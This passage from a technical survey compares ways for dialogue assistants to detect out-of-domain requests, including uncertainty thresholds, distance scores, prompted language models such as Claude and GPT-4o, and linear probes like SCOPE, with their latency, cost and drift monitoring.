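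Fine-tuning mattered much more than the threshold. When every BookData utterance was sent to the language model, fine-tuning raised the share of out-of-domain utterances caught from 40.3% to 69.8%, and in-domain accuracy from 76.8% to 85.6%. But only 50.8% of the utterances the fine-tuned model rejected were out-of-domain.

Zaera and colleagues report, by type, the share of utterances sent to the language model. Each range runs from the share at the highest threshold to the share at the lowest.

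| Dataset | Out-of-domain utterances sent | Misclassified in-domain utterances sent |
|---|---|---|
| Curekart | 70–96% | 40–88% |
| SOFMattress | 84–98% | 53–87% |
| Powerplay11 | 79–98% | 65–97% |

The score therefore finds many of the classifier's errors as well as unfamiliar requests. But even at the highest threshold, 30% of Curekart's out-of-domain utterances never reach the language model, so the assistant acts on the classifier's wrong prediction. Zaera and colleagues don't report the overall share of traffic sent to the language model, the latency or the price, so their claim of efficiency is based on the design rather than on measured savings.

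Other systems shorten the list of intents in a similar way. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* measures uncertainty by how much five fine-tuned BERT models disagree. It then gives the language model only the most likely intents, enough to cover 85% of the probability. This cut the list by about 80% on one dataset and 50% on another, but the right intent was missing from the shortened list in nearly one case in ten.

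### The time each decision takes

At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured on CLINC150, a machine that processes one sentence at a time could handle 96 sentences per second with plain BERT (10.4 milliseconds each), 58 with SNGP (17.4) and 12 with an ensemble of ten networks (84.5). A user would hardly notice any of these delays, so the main benefit of a single-pass method is that it needs fewer servers than an ensemble.

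Dropout can be faster than the 85.6 milliseconds that Liu and colleagues measured. *Distribution Calibration for Out-of-Domain Detection with Bayesian Approximation* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) reports a dropout method that adds only 0.41% to the prediction time of a softmax detector. Such a small increase suggests that the method repeats only the last part of the network or runs the passes in parallel. SNGP's speed advantage over an efficient form of dropout is therefore much smaller.

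A language model call takes far longer than any of these methods. Arora and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds per query for a small fine-tuned encoder and 2.3 seconds for Claude v3 Haiku, a 2024 language model. They then combined the two, using ten dropout passes to decide which queries to send to the language model. The combination took 1.0 second on average and had an F1 of 0.696, compared with 0.736 for the language model alone and 0.658 for the encoder alone.

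If the ten passes ran one after another, they took 0.3 seconds, and the remaining time implies that about 30% of queries went to the language model. A single-pass score that selected the same queries would cut the average time to about 0.7 seconds. A more accurate score can save more time than a faster one by sending fewer queries to the language model.

### Changes after deployment

A threshold becomes outdated when users change what they ask or how they ask it. If a bank renames its savings account, valid requests will contain a name that was not in the classifier's training data, and their uncertainty scores may rise. Exchangeability then fails, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds. The developer has to collect recent in-domain utterances and use them to set the threshold again.

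The share of requests that the detector flags can give early warning that users' requests are changing. A detector that flags 5% of valid requests and catches 95% of out-of-domain ones will flag 9.5% of all traffic if 5% of requests are out-of-domain. If the flagged share rises to 15%, users may be making more unsupported requests, or they may be wording supported ones differently. Labelling a sample of the flagged requests can distinguish the two. The sample should also include accepted requests, because the detector misses some out-of-domain ones.

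In *A unified uncertainty-informed approach for risk management of deep learning models*, Xue, Chung and colleagues (2026) use SNGP to decide when to involve a person and when to retrain the model. They divide SNGP's variance into three bands. The lower boundary is the variance that best separates correct from wrong predictions on validation data, as measured by *Youden's index*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The upper boundary is the highest variance in that data. In the lowest band, the system can use the model's prediction if the consequences of a mistake are acceptable. In the higher bands, a person may need to check the case, and repeated high uncertainty can trigger retraining.

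Both boundaries have weaknesses. Youden's index weights the two error rates equally, so it doesn't account for base rates or the harm a wrong action causes. A high quantile would be safer than a maximum, which depends on a single example. One mislabelled out-of-domain utterance in the validation data could raise the maximum so far that the top band is almost empty.

Xue and colleagues tested the approach on health survey data and handwritten digits, not on dialogue. They trained a diabetes classifier on data from white non-Hispanic people and tested it on data from other groups, with added noise to enlarge the difference. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.9%, while SNGP's average variance rose almost fivefold, from 0.0085 to 0.0407. The variance of a deep ensemble rose more than sixfold, so this test does not show that SNGP detects such changes better than an ensemble does.

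Adding an intent requires a new threshold and changes to the stored statistics or weights. Mahalanobis distance needs a new class centre and an updated covariance matrix, and SNGP needs new output weights and a new precision matrix. Retraining the encoder invalidates every stored centre and matrix. Recomputing them takes one pass over the training utterances, so the developer needs to keep those utterances. For CLINC150's 15,000 training utterances, the pass would take about four minutes at SNGP's measured speed.

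The validation data must change as well. Once the bank's assistant can close accounts, "close my savings account" is no longer out-of-domain, and leaving it labeled that way would move the threshold in the wrong direction. The calibration set also needs in-domain examples of the new intent, or the guarantee will not cover requests for it.

A language model behind the classifier may need less maintenance. When Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on Curekart's intent descriptions, it did about as well on the other two HINT3 datasets as models fine-tuned on those datasets' own descriptions. A developer may therefore be able to add an intent to the language model by writing a description of it, but the classifier and the uncertainty score still need refitting because they determine which requests reach the language model.

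## Do large language models still need a separate detector?

A large language model can reject out-of-domain requests without any training data, because a developer can describe the supported intents in its prompt. On CLINC150, a small commercial model with such a prompt does about as well as the best distance score from a fine-tuned encoder. But it takes hundreds of times longer per request and returns a label instead of a score whose cutoff the developer can adjust. Both approaches are less reliable on out-of-domain requests that resemble a supported intent.

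### Detection by prompt

A prompted model receives the list of intents with the user's utterance. *Beyond the Known* prompts ChatGPT to act as an out-of-domain detector, lists each supported intent with a few examples, and asks for either one of those intents or "unknown". In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) instead present each intent as a *tool* (a function the model can call) and add a "fallback" tool for everything else. Requiring the model to call a tool prevents badly formatted answers.

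A prompted model uses what it learned in pretraining to compare the meaning of the utterance with the names or descriptions of the intents, rather than measuring distance from training examples. It may therefore recognise "the machine swallowed my plastic" as a problem with a bank card even if no training example uses those words. The drawback is that the boundary depends on how well the names describe the intents.

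Language models did poorly at this task in early tests. When Arora and colleagues tested them on six datasets of real queries in 2024, Claude v3 Haiku detected 60% of out-of-domain queries on average, with a range from 96% on one shopping dataset to 4% on another. In *Intent Classification for Bank Chatbots through LLM Fine-Tuning*, Lajčinová, Valábek and Spišiak (2024) gave language models three candidate intents and the option "invalid". Without fine-tuning, three models wrongly accepted 14%, 32% and 74% of out-of-domain requests to a Slovak bank's chatbot, while a fine-tuned Slovak BERT with a confidence threshold accepted 6.3%. Fine-tuning lowered the language models' rates to between 4% and 7%, so they had enough capacity for the task.

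Without fine-tuning, newer models detect out-of-domain inputs much better than older ones. On BANKING77, Sali and Toraman report an out-of-domain F1 of 71.6 for GPT-4o, compared with 33.8 for GPT-3.5 in earlier work, although the prompts and data splits differed.

### Claude and RoBERTa on CLINC150

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, August 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, with conventional intent classifiers on the full CLINC150 test set of 4,500 in-domain and 1,000 out-of-domain utterances. Claude's prompt contained the intent names and a required output format, but no example utterances. Claude could also answer "oos", for out-of-scope.

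The main baseline was RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on 15,000 in-domain utterances and 250 out-of-domain utterances labeled as a separate class. It rejects a request only if this class scores higher than all 150 intents, so the comparison does not test a distance score. For reference, the table also includes results for a distance score from the earlier experiment by Podolskiy and colleagues. The share of valid requests rejected is calculated from the published recall and F1.

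| System | How it rejects | Out-of-domain caught | Valid requests rejected | Out-of-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Extra class | 36.4% | 1.0% | 51.7 |
| RoBERTa | Extra class | 58.1% | 0.2% | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Answers "oos" | 85.6% | 3.5% | 85.0 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | Threshold on distance | 95.0% | 6.8% | 84.2 |

RoBERTa's result repeats a known weakness of the extra class. In 2019, BERT caught 59.2% of out-of-domain requests with the same number of out-of-domain training examples. RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance uses no such examples, yet it nearly equals Claude Haiku 4.5's F1 and might score higher at another threshold. This comparison is rough, because the two RoBERTa models were trained differently and the 95% threshold comes from the test data. But it gives no reason to think Claude detects out-of-domain requests better than a good distance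 score.

Claude's in-domain accuracy was 89.2% and RoBERTa's was 96.0%, so Claude made about 306 more mistakes on the 4,500 valid requests. Rodrigues and Vas nevertheless describe the two accuracies as comparable. In about a third of its mistakes on these requests, Claude wrongly rejected the request as out-of-domain, and in the rest it chose the wrong intent.

Claude handled 88.5% of the 5,500 requests correctly and RoBERTa 89.1%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The tie depends on the test set's large share of out-of-domain requests, 18%. At the same error rates, Claude would be ahead only if more than about 20% of requests were out-of-domain. If only 5% were, RoBERTa would handle 94% of requests correctly and Claude 89%.

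Claude did worse on ATIS, an older dataset of questions about flights, where its accuracy was 84.1% and RoBERTa's was 95.9%. Some ATIS labels combine two intents, such as flight and airfare, and Claude often returned plausible but unofficial combinations. A classifier learns these conventions from training examples, but they aren't clear from a list of label names.

### Changing intent lists and noisy speech

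The strongest argument for a prompted model is that a developer can change its intents by editing a list. To test this, Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150's intents between two imaginary apps, with 75 intents each. They trained RoBERTa only on the first app. It classified 96.8% of that app's requests correctly and none of the second app's, because it had no outputs for the new intents. Claude, given the relevant app's list of intents, scored 94.3% on the first app and 93.9% on the second.

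RoBERTa was certain to score zero because it can't add intents without retraining. A fairer comparison would be with a method that doesn't need retraining, such as nearest neighbours. Rodrigues and Vas tested a nearest-neighbour method on the full dataset, using MiniLM sentence embeddings and five examples per intent, and its accuracy was only 64.2%. Claude's advantage for a new app with little data is therefore probably real, although a developer with enough examples could also retrain RoBERTa.

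The experiment measured how well each system recognised supported intents but did not test how well it rejected unsupported ones. If an assistant serves only the first app, all requests meant for the second are out-of-domain, and a detector should reject them.

Claude also lost less accuracy to speech recognition errors than the word-count classifier did. Rodrigues and Vas converted 120 CLINC150 utterances to synthetic speech, added white noise and transcribed the result with Whisper, a speech recognition model. With noise as strong as the speech, the transcripts had a word error rate of 29%. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean speech to 92.5%, and the word-count classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%. The test did not include RoBERTa, so it does not show whether a language model tolerates noise better than a fine-tuned encoder. It also measured intent accuracy, not out-of-domain detection.

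### Near out-of-domain requests

Sali and Toraman tested GPT-4o on harder requests by removing half of the intents in each dataset and treating their utterances as out-of-domain. They also tried a hybrid in which a small classifier proposes one intent, and GPT-4o sees examples of that intent and then accepts or rejects it. One prompt for the hybrid was neutral, and another told GPT-4o to be sceptical.

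The last row shows the multi-cluster detector of Xu and colleagues, which measures distances between MiniLM embeddings. They also removed half the intents, but used different splits and tuned the detector with some out-of-domain examples. Each cell gives F1 on out-of-domain requests, then F1 on known intents.

| Method | BANKING77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with a confidence threshold | 61.1; 92.7 | 70.4; 95.9 |
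| GPT-4o, intent names only | 71.6; 77.2 | 84.5; 88.5 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples per intent | 68.9; 90.6 | 90.6; 94.8 |
| Hybrid, neutral prompt | 75.0; 93.0 | 96.2; 95.8 |
| Hybrid, sceptical prompt | 85.9; 89.7 | 93.6; 90.5 |
| Multi-cluster distance | 88.2; 74.9 | 92.0; 80.0 |

GPT-4o had much more trouble with BANKING77, where all the intents concern banking. Given only the intent names, it missed 34% of the unsupported requests. Given ten examples per intent, it recognised supported requests better but missed 45% of the unsupported ones. Sali and Toraman suspect that mislabelled and overlapping examples in the dataset partly explain this.

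A distance score from an encoder with 22 million weights detected out-of-domain inputs on BANKING77 about as well as the best hybrid did, though the full system again did much worse on known intents.

GPT-4o's advantage was also smaller on requests to real assistants in banking, insurance and telecommunications. Given only intent names, it caught 81% to 85% of unsupported requests, while the small classifier's threshold caught 82% to 86%. GPT-4o was better at recognising supported requests in two of the three datasets.

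Long lists of intents still hurt detection, though less than they did with ChatGPT. GPT-4o caught 87.4% of out-of-domain requests when 37 CLINC150 intents were supported, but 78.7% when 112 were. The hybrid, whose prompt contains only one candidate intent, dropped from 97.9% to 94.9%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and most evidence on newer models is indirect. *Skill-Use* (2026) tests whether AI agents load a *skill*, a packaged set of instructions, when a task doesn't need it. Loading an unneeded skill resembles accepting a near out-of-domain request. All six models avoided the skill when the task contained a clear cue, such as the name of a different software framework. On some tasks that shared a skill's subject but did not need its procedure, all six loaded it anyway. The models disagreed on nine of the 53 tasks, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the wrong choices on those, which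 suggests that stronger models are not always more cautious about when their instructions apply.

### Distance scores on a language model's representations

A developer can also compute a distance score from the language model's own vectors. Models such as LLaMA process text from left to right, so the last token's vector can contain information from the whole utterance and be used to represent it.

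Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Without fine-tuning, every size detected text from a different kind of task almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The researchers then treated half of CLINC150's banking intents as in-domain and the other half as out-of-domain. *Cosine distance*, which depends on the angle between two representations, had an AUROC of 0.891 with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest. A little fine-tuning to generate the intent's name raised the smallest model's AUROC to 0.964, slightly above that of the largest model without fine-tuning.

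Cosine distance also needed little data. With five examples per intent, it reached 0.962 on the banking intents, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.863 because there were too few examples to estimate a covariance matrix.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues explain the success of cosine distance by the spread of the representations. In RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 sentences was 0.999, so nearly all the vectors pointed the same way and their angles were of little use for telling sentences apart. In LLaMA it was 0.473. This explanation is plausible for models without fine-tuning, but it does not explain why a fine-tuned RoBERTa also did badly with Mahalanobis distance (0.821, against 0.958 for LLaMA), since that score removes any direction the vectors share. Podolskiy and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning places the centres of different intents almost at right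 angles.

Arora and colleagues combined a prompt with a distance score. They asked Mistral-7B to choose a supported intent, with no option to reject. They then compared the utterance's representation with those of the chosen intent's training examples and rejected it if the average similarity was too low. On Powerplay11, the gaming chatbot's queries, the distance check raised the share of out-of-domain queries caught from 20.5% to 95.0%, but in-domain accuracy fell from 68.9% to 41.1%. The trade-off was better on Curekart, where detection rose from 37.6% to 78.2% and in-domain accuracy fell from 86.3% to 73.6%. The check took about 0.3 seconds.

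In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) look at how a representation changes from layer to layer. They use *sparse autoencoders*, networks that translate a layer's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their method keeps the ten strongest features in each layer and counts how often one feature follows another on in-domain text. An utterance gets a high score if its sequence of features is unusual.

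With the 2-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 2, the method had an AUROC of 0.970 on SNIPS and 0.953 on ROSTD, but only 0.739 on CLINC150. The 9-billion-weight version reached 0.836 on CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson argue that the features are too coarse to separate 150 narrow intents. Fine-tuned BERT with Mahalanobis distance reached 0.973 with about a twentieth of the smaller Gemma's weights, so a larger model does not necessarily give better features for detection.

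### SCOPE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, published in June, describe a detector for services built on a language model. It stops unsupported requests before the model starts to generate a reply. The language model stays unchanged, and the detector reads the last token's vector $z_\ell(x)$ at one layer $\ell$. A *linear probe*, which is a small logistic classifier, turns this vector into a score between 0 and 1:

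$$S(x) = \sigma(w^\top z_\ell(x) + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. SCOPE is a supervised detector rather than a distance score, because the developer trains one probe per layer on in-domain and out-of-domain examples. The developer then keeps the layer that best separates further examples of both kinds.

Conformal calibration on $M$ separate in-domain examples sets the threshold. For a target false-rejection rate of $\varepsilon$, the probability of rejecting a valid request is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$. Like other conformal guarantees, this bound covers only false rejections, and only on average. In one test with a 5% target, the detector rejected 8.6% of valid requests.

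SCOPE also monitors the stream of requests for an unusual number of rejections. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by $p_1/\bar\varepsilon$ after each rejection and by $(1-p_1)/(1-\bar\varepsilon)$ after each acceptance, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the guaranteed limit on false rejections and $p_1$ is a higher rejection rate that the developer chooses in advance. With $\bar\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.3$, the factors are 6 and 0.74, so three rejections in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 216, above the alarm level of 100. If the rejection rate never exceeds 5%, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

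An alarm means that the stream differs from the calibration data, but it does not confirm that any particular rejection was right. With these settings, the evidence grows in the long run only if the detector rejects more than about 15% of requests. Traffic with 10% unsupported requests could stay below that level, so an operator who wants to detect smaller changes needs a lower $p_1$.

In the main comparison, which used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the probe had an AUROC of 0.958 on BANKING77, compared with 0.671 for Mahalanobis distance. The probe had an unfair advantage because it was trained on out-of-domain examples. Another experiment in the same paper gave very different results. Each cell in the next table shows AUROC, followed by the share of inputs rejected at a 5% target.

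| In-domain data | Test inputs | Linear probe | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Text from a translation dataset | 1.00; 100% | 1.00; 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98; 94% | 0.99; 92% |
| 38 banking intents | 39 other banking intents | 0.45; 4% | 0.70; 18% |
| 38 banking intents | Paraphrases of supported requests | 0.60; 13% | 1.00; 100% |
| Film reviews | More film reviews | 0.50; 6% | 0.50; 5% |

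The probe did slightly worse than chance on unsupported banking intents. Its AUROC on the same dataset was 0.958 in the main comparison, and Li, Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the probe's training data included examples of the test intents in the main comparison but not in this experiment. If so, it learns to recognise particular unsupported intents and does not generalise to others.

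Mahalanobis distance rejected all 500 supported requests that another language model, Qwen2.5, had reworded without changing their intent, but it caught only 18% of requests for unsupported banking intents. Distance in this representation therefore reflected style much more than intent. Paraphrases by a language model may share a style that customers' own wording lacks, so the score could reject fewer real requests. But an assistant that used this score would reject valid requests whenever users started to write differently.

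### Speed, price and control

Rodrigues and Vas measured a median of 981 milliseconds per request for Claude and 2.4 for RoBERTa on a local machine. One Claude request in twenty took longer than 1,787 milliseconds. They consider 500 milliseconds the limit for natural conversation, so this delay matters most for voice assistants. If an assistant already calls a language model to write each reply, the same call might also be used to check whether to reject the request, which would avoid much of the extra delay.

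Price matters less for a small service. Claude cost $0.25 per thousand requests, so a service would pay $2.50 a day for 10,000 requests and $250 a day for a million. Rodrigues and Vas count RoBERTa as free, which leaves out the cost of the computer that runs it.

A service that runs its own language model can add a detector with almost no extra delay. Li, Wang and colleagues measured 9.6 milliseconds for one pass through the language model; the linear probe added 0.2 milliseconds and Mahalanobis distance added 0.4. These methods need access to the model's internal vectors, which commercial services such as Claude do not normally provide. A developer who uses such a service can put a separate small encoder in front of it.

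A numerical score also gives the developer finer control. To halve the rate of false rejections, the developer moves a threshold and checks the result on stored scores. With a prompted model, the developer has to change the wording and run the test again. In Sali and Toraman's hybrid, the neutral prompt caught 62.7% of unsupported BANKING77 requests, the sceptical prompt caught 84.0%, and a third prompt, which added examples of the next most likely intents, caught 70.7%. If the model's provider reports the probability of each possible answer, the developer can set a threshold on the probability of "unknown" instead of rewriting the prompt.

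A small classifier is also more repeatable. A deterministic network with fixed weights gives the same utterance the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. A language model's answer can vary between runs, and its provider may replace the model, so the developer has to repeat the tests. Sali and Toraman report that ChatGPT's labels in the *Beyond the Known* experiments became less consistent as prompts grew longer.

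The hybrid keeps prompts short, but it still calls the language model for every request, even when the small classifier is almost certain. Sali and Toraman suggest calling the language model only when the classifier is unsure, as Zaera and colleagues do. This again requires a good uncertainty score from the small classifier.
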